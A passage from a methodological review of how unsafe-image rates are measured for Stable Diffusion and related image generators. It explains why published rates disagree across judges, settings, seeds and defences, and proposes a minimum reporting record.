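| Unsafe rate of Large | 24.3% | 28.0% |
| Unsafe rate of Turbo | 32.3% | 20.0% |

The small number of prompts could explain the reversal. On these 30 prompts, the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about ±5 points, assuming ρ = 0.5, so Turbo is probably safer on them. For similar prompts in general, the margin is about ±9 points, even if the two models' unsafe probabilities correlate at 0.8. Another 30 prompts written in the same way could easily show no difference or a difference in the opposite direction.

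Damaged images probably don't explain why Large's unsafe rate is higher than Turbo's. On the complicated 4chan prompts, 80% of Large's images were damaged, compared with 66% of Turbo's. The judge passes nearly all damaged images, so damage should lower Large's rate more. If the 30 long prompts had a similar effect, damage would have narrowed the gap between the two models, but nobody measured damage on those prompts.

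The unstated settings could matter more. Turbo already has guidance built in, so adding ordinary guidance would apply it twice and might change or spoil its pictures. Too many or too few steps could also shift either model's rate. Without the settings, we can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

The judge has a clear influence. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* repeated its evaluation with a second judge, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier:

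| Prompt set | Prompts | Large | Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P sample | 220 | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| Lexica | 404 | 18.7% | 21.6% |
| 4chan | 500 | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| Short template prompts | 30 | 41.0% | 43.0% |
| Long template prompts | 30 | 38.3% | 33.7% |

Turbo is still safer on the long prompts, but the gap shrinks from 8.0 to 4.6 points. On three of the other four sets, Turbo is less safe. Weighting the sets by their number of prompts gives 10.9% for Large and 13.4% for Turbo, so under this judge the study's overall result matches Ziv and Sharif's. But this judge matched human labels less often than the moderation tool did, so its results deserve less weight.

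The subject of the prompts may also matter. Ziv and Sharif found Turbo less safe than Large on nudity, but on violence they measured a lower rate of unsafe images for Turbo. The 30 long prompts include violence and other subjects besides sex. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), the source of Ziv and Sharif's violence prompts, suggests a reason for the difference. It tested eight image models and found that more capable ones tended to produce more unsafe images, probably because they follow instructions better. A scene with several people and a weapon is harder to draw than a single nude figure, so a student model that follows complex prompts less closely could be safer on violence and still produce more nudity. To test this, researchers would need to run both models at their recommended settings on the same prompts and report results for each subject separately.

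## Why published rates for Stable Diffusion 1.x disagree

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has been a standard test model for image-safety research since 2022. Researchers all test the same public weights, but the unsafe rates they report for whole prompt lists range from 19% to 49%.

Schramowski and colleagues measured the baseline rate of 39% on I2P. A year later, *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reported 18.92% on four prompt lists of its own. Two later papers used I2P again. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found a lower rate than the baseline, 27%, while *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) found a higher one, 49%, on 300 of the prompts. The table adds three tests that focused on nudity or split the results by subject, including one from *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image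 Generation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). All rows are for version 1.4 without a defence. A dash means the test's description doesn't give the value.

| Study | Prompts | Images per prompt | Judge and threshold | Guidance | Sampler, steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schramowski and colleagues | I2P, 4,703 | 10 | Q16 or NudeNet (genitalia), – | stored for each prompt | linear multistep, – | 39% of images |
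| Meng and colleagues | I2P, 4,703 | – | Q16 or NudeNet (genitalia, breasts, buttocks), 0.7 for NudeNet | – | – | 27% of images |
| Jeon and colleagues | I2P, 50 in each of six categories | 10 runs | Q16 or NudeNet (body parts –), – | – | – | 49% of images |
| Qu and colleagues | 1,434 from four sources | 3 | their own classifier, – | – | – | 18.92% of images |
| Pan and colleagues | I2P, in three groups | – | NudeNet for nudity, Q16 for the rest, – | 7.5 | DDIM, 100 | 61% nudity, 36% illegal activity, 45% violence |
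| *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* | I2P, 4,703 | 1 | NudeNet (nine exposed parts), – | 7.5 | – | 796 detections |
| Xie and colleagues | I2P, 4,703 | – | NudeNet (eight exposed parts), 0.6 | stored for each prompt | DDIM, 50 | 659 detections |

No row is complete. Results for version 1.5 are even harder to compare with these because *ART* counted prompts with at least one flagged image among five, and Han and Lee used a judge that combines NudeNet with OpenAI's moderation tool.

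The 39% also appears in later papers, which can make it look better confirmed than it is. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* has an appendix that lists unsafe rates in the seven I2P categories for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two settings of Safe Latent Diffusion. All 21 numbers match those of Schramowski and colleagues to the last digit, so they were almost certainly copied. For image quality, the paper reports results from its own rerun of Safe Latent Diffusion, with an FID of 25.29 at the strongest setting, compared with the published 18.76.

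### Detections of body parts are not unsafe images

The last two results in the table are counts. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* calls the 796 "images with exposed body parts", but its figure splits the results by body part, so one picture can appear in several groups. Dividing 796 by 4,703 gives 16.9%, which therefore may not be the share of images that are unsafe.

Xie and colleagues give the full breakdown of their 659 detections, which include 289 of female breasts, 151 of bellies and 108 of armpits. A picture of one naked woman could add to all three counts. If each body part counts at most once per picture, the detections come from at least 289 pictures and at most 659. With one image per prompt, between 6.1% and 14.0% of pictures have any detection. If two armpits in one picture count as two detections, the share could be even lower.

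The gap between 796 and 659 has several possible causes. Both tests used the seeds stored in I2P, but they differed in guidance scale and in the number of body parts counted. The NudeNet threshold, sampler and step count may have differed too.

### How prompts produce the 18.92%

Qu and colleagues tested version 1.4 on four very different lists of prompts. They took 500 toxic sentences from 4chan and 404 prompts found on Lexica with 66 keywords. They wrote 30 more by inserting unsafe phrases into a fixed template. As a harmless comparison, they used 500 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

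| Prompt list | Prompts | Unsafe images |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 30 | 68.89% |
| Lexica | 404 | 39.27% |
| 4chan | 500 | 18.13% |
| COCO captions | 500 | 0.27% |
| All | 1,434 | 18.92% |

The overall rate is an average weighted by the number of prompts in each list, and more than a third of the prompts are harmless captions. Leaving those out raises the rate to 28.9%. Giving the four lists equal weight instead raises it to 31.6%.

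The 39.27% for Lexica is close to the 39% on I2P, whose prompts also come from Lexica. This is probably a coincidence, because the two studies searched for different keywords and used different judges. Qu and colleagues trained a classifier with separate outputs for sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* later used this classifier as a second judge.

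The results for the template prompts are closer to a replication. Jeon and colleagues ran version 1.4 on them with the same classifier and found 74%, about five points above the original 69%. The original test had only 90 images for this list. If the second had ten per prompt and ρ is 0.5, the choice of seeds alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 8 points in either direction. So with the same version, prompts and judge, the two results agree as far as tests this small can show.

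### The 39% and the 27%

The most puzzling pair is the 39% from Schramowski and colleagues and the 27% from Meng and colleagues. Both papers tested version 1.4 on I2P, and both treated an image as unsafe if Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. The later paper has a lower rate in every category:

| Category | Schramowski and colleagues | Meng and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40% | 23% | 17 points |
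| Shocking | 52% | 37% | 15 points |
| Harassment | 34% | 20% | 14 points |
| Self-harm | 40% | 27% | 13 points |
| Sexual | 35% | 23% | 12 points |
| Violence | 43% | 32% | 11 points |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 23% | 11 points |
| Overall | 39% | 27% | 12 points |

Model version can't explain the gap, because both tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4. The tests also disagree on later versions. Schramowski and colleagues found 40% for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and Meng and colleagues found 24% for version 2.1. Those two versions are not identical, but Jeon and colleagues measured rates only two percentage points apart for them. Something in Meng and colleagues' test appears to lower the rate for more than one model.

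**Prompts.** A different selection of prompts within each category could explain the gap. A different mix of categories could not, because the lowest category rate in the first study is 34%, so no weighting of the seven categories could bring its overall rate down to 27%. Meng and colleagues describe I2P as a set of 4,703 prompts and don't mention using a subset for this test. However, in another table they report an I2P rate of 14.82% for version 2.1, instead of 24%, without explaining the difference. The two figures must therefore come from different prompts, judges or settings.

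A subset of the prompts can give a different rate from the full list. Jeon and colleagues found 49% on 300 prompts, while the original study averaged about 40% for the same six categories. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the margin of error would be about ±4 points if the 300 prompts were selected at random. Nearly half of the excess comes from the sexual category, where the rate was 63% instead of 35%, while the rate for violence was the same in both studies. Jeon and colleagues may have selected more explicit prompts or counted more body parts as nudity, but the paper specifies neither.

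**Seeds.** Random differences between seeds are far too small to explain the 12-point gap. Even if Meng and colleagues generated only one image per prompt, the 95% margin for the difference between two runs of the same 4,703 prompts is at most ±1.3 points. This limit holds for any value of ρ because the prompt list is fixed. The gap is about 17 standard errors. Seed noise could plausibly produce such a gap only if each study had used about 120 images or fewer.

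The calculation assumes that each prompt has its own starting noise. Using one seed for a whole run could have a larger effect, but in the 5 × 5 experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, rates typically differed by only about two points between generation seeds.

**Counting rule.** Both papers report a share of images. If the 27% were actually an any-of-K rate, the per-image rate would be even lower and the gap would be wider. The averaging method hardly matters, since a simple mean of the seven categories gives 39.7% and 26.4%, each within a percentage point of the published overall rate.

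**Safety checker.** A researcher who forgets to turn off Stable Diffusion's safety checker will measure a lower rate. Meng and colleagues probably didn't make this mistake, because they list the model with the checker separately, at 21%.

**NudeNet.** Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, while Meng and colleagues also counted breasts and buttocks. At a given threshold, counting more body parts can only add flags, so this difference should raise the later paper's rate, not lower it. The later paper's threshold of 0.7 may remove some flags, but it can't remove many. The breakdown by Xie and colleagues includes only 22 detections of genitalia, so they appeared in at most 0.5% of the images. If NudeNet contributed that little to the original 39%, nearly all of it came from Q16.

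This makes Q16 the most likely source of the gap. Neither paper states which release of Q16 it used or where it set the boundary between safe and unsafe. These details matter most if many images lie near the boundary, and there is evidence that many do. Qu and colleagues labelled 800 images by hand and tested several judges on 40% of them. Q16 classified 70% of these correctly and caught 73% of the unsafe ones, but only 49% of the images it flagged were unsafe. These figures imply that it flagged about 30% of the safe images.

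If Q16 had the same error rates on I2P, a measured 39% would correspond to a true rate of only about 20%, and roughly six flags in ten would be wrong. A version of Q16 with a false-positive rate 15 points lower would flag 27% of the same images. This explanation is possible but has not been demonstrated. The labels came from three annotators who agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49 (1 would be perfect agreement). Their definition of unsafe also differs from the one Q16 learned.

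Meng and colleagues don't report the guidance scale, sampler or step count for this test, so settings could contribute to the disagreement. But a difference in guidance alone doesn't fit the pattern. In the sweep by Pan and colleagues, removing guidance lowered the rates for violence and illegal activity by only six or seven points from their values at 7.5, whereas the two papers differ by 11 points in both categories. Guidance also affected nudity far more than violence in that sweep, but the gap between the two papers is nearly the same for sexual and violent prompts.

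The published information isn't enough to determine what causes the gap. Applying both versions of the judge to one set of 4,703 images would show how much of it comes from the judge. The rest would have to come from the settings or the prompts.

### The causes ranked by measured size

Other pairs of papers may disagree for other reasons. The table ranks the main causes by the largest shift in the rate when, as far as the papers show, only that cause was changed. Several rows come from other models because nobody appears to have made the same comparison on version 1.4.

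| Cause | Comparison | Change in the rate | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt list | COCO captions to template prompts, version 1.4 | 0.3% to 68.9% | 69 points |
| Counting rule | per image to any-of-10, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 45.7% to 77.8% | 32 points |
| Guidance scale | 1.5 to 9.0, nudity, version 1.4 | 31% to 60% | 29 points |
| Judge | Q16 or NudeNet to the classifier by Qu and colleagues, version 1.4 | 49% to 25% | 24 points |
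| Model version | 1.4 to 2.1 | 49% to 43% | 6 points |
| Step count | 50 to 16, FLUX Dev, nudity | 25.6% to 28.1% | 2.5 points |
| Seeds | two runs of I2P, calculated | – | at most 1.3 points |

The order of the rows depends partly on how much each study varied the factor. COCO captions are clearly not a test of unsafe prompts, so the first row is an extreme case. The 4chan and template prompts were both chosen to be unsafe, yet their rates still differ by 51 points. The guidance row also covers a wide range. Raising guidance from 4.5 to 9.0, a more likely difference between two papers, increased nudity by nine points and violence by two.

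The effect of the judge depends on the prompts. Jeon and colleagues found that switching judges halved the rate on I2P but changed it only from 72% to 74% on the template prompts. The template prompts name the unsafe content openly, so they probably produce clear-cut images that both judges recognise. On I2P, the largest relative drop was for harassment, from 43% to 11%. Much of that drop may be because the second classifier has no output for harassment.

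A small average effect can also hide a large effect on one subject. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed explicit pictures from its training data, and Schramowski and colleagues found that the sexual rate fell from 35% to 29% while the overall rate rose by one point. Jeon and colleagues found that the sexual rate fell by 18 points between versions 1.4 and 2.0, and the overall rate by four. So a paper that tests only nudity will find a bigger difference between versions than one that uses all of I2P.

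Several possible causes have not been measured reliably for the 1.x models. None of these studies compares versions 1.4 and 1.5 on the same prompts with the same judge. The effect of the sampler is also unknown, because *Concept Corrector* tested seven samplers on version 2.1, using prompts selected for their high detector scores. *ART* varied the image size, but its samples were too small to measure the effect reliably. Differences in the Q16 release and cut-off are the most likely cause of the gap between 39% and 27%, but their effect has not been measured either.

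### Whether relative reductions agree better

Papers on defences usually emphasise how far the defence lowers the unsafe rate more than the baseline rate itself. If two judges differ only in what fraction of unsafe images they catch, the relative reduction should be the same under both, even though the rates differ. Safe Latent Diffusion is a good test case because several papers report results for it on version 1.4. The table shows the unsafe rates on I2P, with the reduction relative to the undefended model in brackets.

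| Defence | Schramowski and colleagues, Q16 or NudeNet | Jeon and colleagues, Q16 or NudeNet | Jeon and colleagues, classifier by Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 49% | 25% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 29% (−26%) | 39% (−20%) | 21% (−16%) |
| medium | 19% (−51%) | 29% (−41%) | 16% (−36%) |
| strong | 13% (−67%) | 21% (−57%) | 15% (−40%) |
| strongest | 9% (−77%) | 18% (−63%) | 13% (−48%) |
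| Negative prompt | 18% (−54%) | 27% (−45%) | 17% (−32%) |

For the weak setting, relative results agree much better than absolute ones. The rates differ by a factor of almost two, but the share of flagged images that remains is between 74% and 84% in all three columns. This advantage disappears for the strongest setting, where the rates again differ by a factor of two and the remaining share varies slightly more, from 23% to 52%.

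One likely reason is false alarms, which make up a larger share of flagged images as the defence gets stronger. Meng and colleagues saw this when they tested their defence, SafePatch, on a set of adversarial prompts called SneakyPrompt. The automatic judge flagged 9% of the images, but the researchers checked them and found none unsafe. The relative reduction in unsafe images was 84% by the judge's count and 100% by the researchers' count.

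The reductions in percentage points are similar in the first two columns. From the weakest setting to the strongest, they were 10, 20, 26 and 30 points in the first study and 10, 20, 28 and 31 in the second. The negative prompt lowered the rate by 21 points in the first and 22 in the second. We would expect this pattern if the second test's rates included about ten extra points that no defence removes, such as additional false alarms. With the other classifier, however, the strongest setting lowered the rate by only 12 points. Subtracting one rate from another cancels out a constant number of false alarms, but it can't correct for classifiers that detect different kinds of content.

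Relative reductions are also comparable only if both papers use the same variant of the defence. For ESD, Meng and colleagues found a reduction of 26% on I2P, from 27% to 20%, while Jeon and colleagues found 51%, from 49% to 24%. The original ESD paper tested two variants, which helps explain the gap. Erasing only the word "nudity" lowered the average of the seven categories by about 30%, and erasing a list of 20 unsafe concepts lowered it by 52%. Jeon and colleagues used the list, and their reduction is almost identical to the original one. Meng and colleagues don't state which variant they used, but their reduction is close to that for "nudity" alone.

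Even body-part counts agree fairly well on how much ESD reduces nudity on I2P, although the two baselines differ by 17%. ESD reduced the count by 83% in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, from 796 to 134, and by 88% in the test by Xie and colleagues, from 659 to 79.

This agreement doesn't extend to other prompts. In the tests by Jeon and colleagues, ESD halved the unsafe rate on I2P but lowered it only from 72% to 70% on the template prompts. At its strongest setting, Safe Latent Diffusion cut the rates on the two lists by 63% and 64%. Adversarial prompts can reverse which defence works better. Meng and colleagues found that Safe Latent Diffusion cut the rate on SneakyPrompt from 55% to 3%, while ESD lowered it only to 36%. On the nudity prompts of Ring-A-Bell, ESD cut the rate from 81% to 21%, while the rate with Safe Latent Diffusion was 82%.

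## What a study should report about its generation settings

Much of the disagreement over Stable Diffusion 1.4 remains unexplained because papers leave out settings they could report in a few words each. Recent papers still differ widely in how much they disclose. For example, *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), which proposes a method for adjusting existing defences to the image as it emerges, reports the sampler and step count but not the guidance scale.

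### What eight recent papers report

The table covers eight papers from 2025 and 2026. A dash means the paper's description of its settings doesn't give the value, and a number in brackets is calculated from the published counts.

| Paper | Guidance scale | Sampler | Steps | Images per prompt | Judge threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Decoupled Safety Control* | – | DDPM | 50 | (1) | 0.6 |
| Han and Lee | 7.5 | DDIM or Euler | 50 or 28 | 1 | 0.5 |
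| *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* | 7.0 | – | 30 | 10 | 0.6 for NudeNet |
| Ziv and Sharif | 3.5 or 5 | Euler | 4, 28 or 50 | 5 | 0.2 for NudeNet |
| Kil and colleagues | 7.5 | DDIM | 50 | (1) | none, four labels |
| Xie and colleagues | stored for each prompt | DDIM | 50 | – | 0.6 |
| Jeon and colleagues | – | – | – | 10 | – |
| Meng and colleagues | – | – | – | – | 0.7 for NudeNet |

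All eight studies name the model version. Six give the step count, five give the guidance scale, and five give the sampler. Only three report every setting in the table.

These papers are not a random sample. The last three all tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, and the first two came from a search that included the words "seeds per prompt". That search was more likely to find papers that report these details, so the field as a whole may report them less often.

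Some studies also omit image size and seeds. Kil and colleagues generated 512 × 512 images with fixed seeds for each prompt, but neither *Decoupled Safety Control* nor Han and Lee state the size or the seeds.

*Decoupled Safety Control* reports uncertainty better than most studies, giving 95% intervals from a bootstrap that resamples prompts. On 1,000 prompts from MMA-Diffusion, its method combined with Safe Latent Diffusion had an unsafe rate of 16.9%, with an interval of 14.7% to 19.2%. With one image per prompt, the ordinary formula for a proportion gives almost the same interval. The paper also reports a paired difference of −12.8 percentage points from a rival method, with an interval of −15.6 to −10.1, which is about a quarter narrower than it would be without pairing.

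Missing settings matter most when two papers disagree. *Decoupled Safety Control* found that 96.2% of images were unsafe when running undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps on 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts. Kil and colleagues also ran the undefended model for 50 steps on 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts, but found 63.8% unsafe. They counted partly unsafe images as safe, which may explain much of the gap. The two papers also used different samplers and may have used different guidance scales, but *Decoupled Safety Control* doesn't report its scale.

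### A sparse record and a fuller one

Anyone repeating the I2P test by Meng and colleagues has to guess every setting in the table except the judge's threshold.

The SafeDIG paper describes a much fuller record, with a file that lists every image with its prompt, category, seed and guidance scale. The evaluation adds separate labels from Q16 and NudeNet as well as the combined one. With the separate labels, readers could see how much of a rate comes from each classifier, which is the main open question about the 39% and 27% rates for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The paper's strict mode, which checks that no images are missing, also requires ten different image numbers for each prompt, so a duplicate can't replace a missing image.

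The paper also publishes its rule for choosing seeds:

seed = 42 + prompt number + image number.

This rule reuses seeds across prompts, which readers can see only because the paper states the rule. If both numbers start at 0, the first prompt gets seeds 42 to 51 and the second gets 43 to 52, so neighbouring prompts share nine of their ten seeds. The 47,030 images come from only 4,712 different seeds. The effect on the rate is probably small, because each seed is used for at most ten prompts. Multiplying the prompt number by ten would give every image its own seed.

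Even this record is unclear about image size. The SafeDIG paper gives the size for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as 512 × 512 for ordinary generation and 256 × 256 for generation with the defence. If both are correct, the published improvement combines the effect of the defence with that of image size. One of the sizes may be a slip in the text, but the per-image file might not settle the question because its listed fields don't include image size.

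Papers that test the same model can use different settings. The SafeDIG paper ran FLUX.1 Dev with 30 steps and a guidance scale of 7.0, while Ziv and Sharif used 50 steps and 3.5, the recommended default. A table that lists both results under "FLUX.1 Dev" would hide this difference.

### What checklists and benchmarks cover

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist, which *Decoupled Safety Control* reprints with its answers. One question is whether the paper specifies all the training and test details needed to understand the results, such as data splits, hyperparameters and the type of optimizer. These examples mostly concern training, and the checklist doesn't specifically mention guidance scale, seeds, images per prompt or the error rates of an automatic judge.

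The guidance on uncertainty is more useful here. Authors should state which sources of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them and what they assumed. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates, which is a common problem when unsafe images are rare. The section on existing software and data recommends stating versions, which would include the judge's version.

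Authors assess their own papers, and their answers can be too favourable. *Decoupled Safety Control* answers "Yes" to the question on experimental details but doesn't state the guidance scale. It follows the released code of earlier methods, so a reader could probably find the value there. But that code may change, and the paper releases no code of its own.

A benchmark can specify some generation settings for everyone who uses it, as I2P does by storing seeds and guidance scales. For some benchmarks, a study should also report how the prompts were selected. According to *InGuard* (2026), Six-CD keeps only prompts that produced unsafe images in at least four of five tries. This filter raises the rate of unsafe images on models similar to the one used for filtering.

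*InGuard* also introduces a benchmark, RevGen, with 10,000 prompts that a language model wrote from real pictures. The model wrote prompts in both English and Chinese for each picture, so some may be near-translations of each other. If every prompt had such a partner and the results within each pair had a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 prompts would give an estimate only as precise as one from about 6,700 independent prompts. A study using RevGen should therefore record the source picture of each prompt and resample pictures instead of prompts when computing confidence intervals.

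### A minimum record

The table sets out a minimum record for an invented study. The intervals are 95% intervals that treat the prompts as a random sample.

| Item | Invented study | Reason to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, no defence, checksum of the weights file | One name can cover several sets of weights |
| Prompts | 1,000, drawn at random from a published list | The rate applies only to similar prompts |
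| Guidance | Scale 3.5, no negative prompt | Guidance can change the rate by tens of points |
| Sampler and steps | Euler, 28 steps | Fewer steps can raise the rate |
| Image size and precision | 1024 × 1024, 16-bit numbers | Both can change the picture for a given seed |
| Filters | No prompt filter, prompt rewriting or safety checker | A forgotten filter lowers the rate |
| Seeds | 10 × prompt number + image number | Others can pair their results and check single images |
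| Software and hardware | Library versions, type of graphics card | Defaults and rounding differ |
| Images | Ten per prompt, none missing | The any-of-K rate depends on K |
| Judge | NudeNet 3.4 detector, confidence 0.6, list of body parts | Each choice can change the rate |
| Per-image rate | 2,000 of 10,000, or 20.0% (18.2% to 21.8%) | Estimates the share of unsafe output |
| Any-of-10 rate | 462 of 1,000, or 46.2% (43.1% to 49.3%) | Estimates the risk over ten tries |
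| Intraclass correlation (ρ) | 0.50 | Others can plan their own N and K |
| Judge error | 170 of 200 flagged images unsafe, 4 of 200 unflagged images unsafe | The judge's rate may not be the true rate |
| Data | One row per image with prompt, seed, score and label | Others can recalculate everything above |

The checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

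Even when a study names its judge and threshold, its measure can still be ambiguous. *Decoupled Safety Control* and the SafeDIG paper both use NudeNet with a threshold of 0.6. The first applies it to the probability that the whole image is nude and the second to the confidence of each detected body part, so the two rates would differ even on identical images.

To correct for the judge's errors, the invented study has people label 200 random flagged images and 200 random unflagged ones. If 85% of the flags are correct, about 1,700 of the 2,000 flagged images are unsafe. If 2% of the 8,000 unflagged images are also unsafe, that adds another 160. The corrected rate is 18.6%, with an interval of roughly 16% to 21% if the 400 labels are independent. Much of the uncertainty comes from the images the judge missed, because each one found in the labeled sample represents 40 in the full set.

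A study that compares several models needs human labels for each of them. For *Decoupled Safety Control*, five PhD students labelled 1,000 images per method without knowing which method had produced them. They labelled 44.1% of the images unsafe for Safe Latent Diffusion combined with the rival method, while NudeNet flagged 29.7%. For the combination with the paper's own method, the rates were 15.3% and 16.9%. NudeNet therefore missed many unsafe images from the first combination but slightly overstated the rate for the second. The improvement was 12.8 points by NudeNet's labels, less than half of the 28.8 points by the students' labels.

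If a study releases the judge's scores as well as its labels, readers can apply other thresholds. For example, a reader can calculate the rate at a threshold of 0.2 or 0.6 if the file includes every NudeNet detection with a confidence of at least 0.2, but a file with only the detections above 0.6 lacks the data needed for the lower threshold.

Reporting a row for each image also helps explain inconsistencies. Han and Lee report an unsafe rate of 21% for their method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the main results and 19% in a later table, apparently for the same 647 prompts. The difference of about 13 images could come from new seeds, a changed setting or a typing error, and the averages don't show which.

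### Why a seed doesn't guarantee the same image

The number of images generated at once can change the starting noise that a seed gives, as can the choice between a processor and a graphics card. If a program sets one seed for a batch of two, the second image gets the next random numbers in the sequence, which differ from those it would get with its own seed.

Even identical noise can lead to slightly different images, because computers round the result of each calculation. With 16-bit numbers, the next value after 1 is about 1.00098. Adding 0.0004 to 1 therefore gives 1, and so does adding another 0.0004. But adding the two small numbers together first and then adding 1 gives 1.00098. Graphics cards split long sums in different ways, so the same calculation can give slightly different results on two cards.

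These differences carry over from one denoising step to the next. They are usually invisible, but an image close to the boundary between two outcomes can end up with a different label. Software updates can cause larger changes. Ziv and Sharif used the default sampler and step schedule that the Diffusers library supplies for each model, so anyone repeating their test needs to know the library's version.

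Researchers can save the starting noise itself instead of relying on the seed. For Stable Diffusion 1.x at 512 × 512 pixels, the noise for one image consists of 16,384 numbers, which take up about 33 kilobytes at 16 bits each, or about 330 megabytes for 10,000 images. Saving the noise avoids differences between random number generators but not differences in rounding. If the sampler adds noise at every step, the study would have to save that noise too, which could take dozens of times as much space.

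Exact reproduction matters mainly for checking a surprising image or comparing two models with the same noise. A study can test it simply by regenerating 100 randomly chosen images on a second machine and reporting how many labels change. If none do, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% for the share of labels that would change between those two machines.

### Closed services

Some commercial image services don't let users set the seed, and some rewrite the prompt before it reaches the model. A study can still report the date of each request, the model name, all the settings the service exposes, the original prompt and, if the service returns it, the rewritten one. If the company keeps the sampler or step count secret, the study should list them as unknown instead of leaving them out.

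Even without access to seeds, researchers can repeat a request to estimate how often a service produces an unsafe image for a given prompt. If the service rewrites the prompt for each request, the estimate includes variation from both the rewriting and the noise. This is the right measure for someone using the service, but researchers can learn little from it about the underlying model. They should also check for identical images, because ten requests are not ten independent draws if the service reuses a seed or returns stored results.

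A study should report the number of refusals separately. Suppose a service refuses 300 of 1,000 requests and the judge flags 35 of the 700 images it returns. The unsafe rate is 3.5% of requests but 5.0% of images. The first rate counts refusals as safe outcomes, and the second includes only images that got past the filter. If a study reports only one of these rates, two services could look equally safe even though one refuses far more often.

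A company may also change the model during the test. Spreading the requests for each prompt across the test prevents a change from affecting only some prompts. Repeating a fixed set of prompts at the start and end can reveal a large change, though not a small one.

Judges can also be closed services. Han and Lee list the model name for OpenAI's moderation service as "text-moderation-latest" and the date as February 2026. The date is essential because a name ending in "latest" can refer to different versions over time. The model name may be a mistake, since it suggests a model for text and they used the service on images. They plan to release all the stored scores, which would let others check the rates even after the service has changed.

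### Costs and objections

Most of the minimum record takes almost no effort to report, because the program already has the information. At the speed of the model that Friedrich and colleagues tested, generating and judging 10,000 images would take about two GPU-hours, though a larger model would need more. Having two people label 400 images at $0.05 per label would cost $40. Reporting ρ and an any-of-K rate requires several images for at least some prompts, but a study with one image per prompt can leave both out and still report a valid per-image rate and interval.

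Full research projects can require much more computing and storage. The SafeDIG paper estimates one to three months of computing for its experiments and around two terabytes of storage. Few readers have the resources to repeat the work, so a good record is more valuable.

Publishing unsafe images can cause harm, but a study can publish their labels and scores without the images. Prompts and seeds are riskier to publish because anyone with the same open model can use them to regenerate the images, and adversarial prompts may also work on other models. For such prompts, a study can publish a number in place of each prompt and give the text only to researchers who apply for it. Others can still calculate the rates, ρ and the intervals from the labels, because they only need to know which images share a prompt.

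A stronger objection is that standard settings encourage researchers to tune their defences to one configuration. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark of safety methods, keeps the sampler and guidance scale fixed to isolate the effect of each method. The comparison is fair at those settings, but a method could still fail when a user changes them.

A defence's own settings can matter just as much. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Han and Lee's controller gave an unsafe rate of 21% when it intervened every five denoising steps and 34% when it intervened every six. They chose the interval on the same prompts they used to report results, so the published rate may be somewhat too low for new prompts. *Decoupled Safety Control* avoids this problem by setting its parameters on separate prompts and keeping them fixed across benchmarks.

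Testing a second configuration is better than dropping the standard one. Kil and colleagues ran their defence with only ten steps and found that it was at least as safe as the other defences that work during sampling, which used 50. The invented study could add 1,000 images at 14 steps and another 1,000 at a guidance scale of 7, using one of the original seeds for each prompt. This would add 20% more images. Under the assumptions used earlier for paired comparisons, each change in the rate would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. Researchers should choose the extra settings before seeing any results, since they could otherwise keep only the ones that make their method look good.
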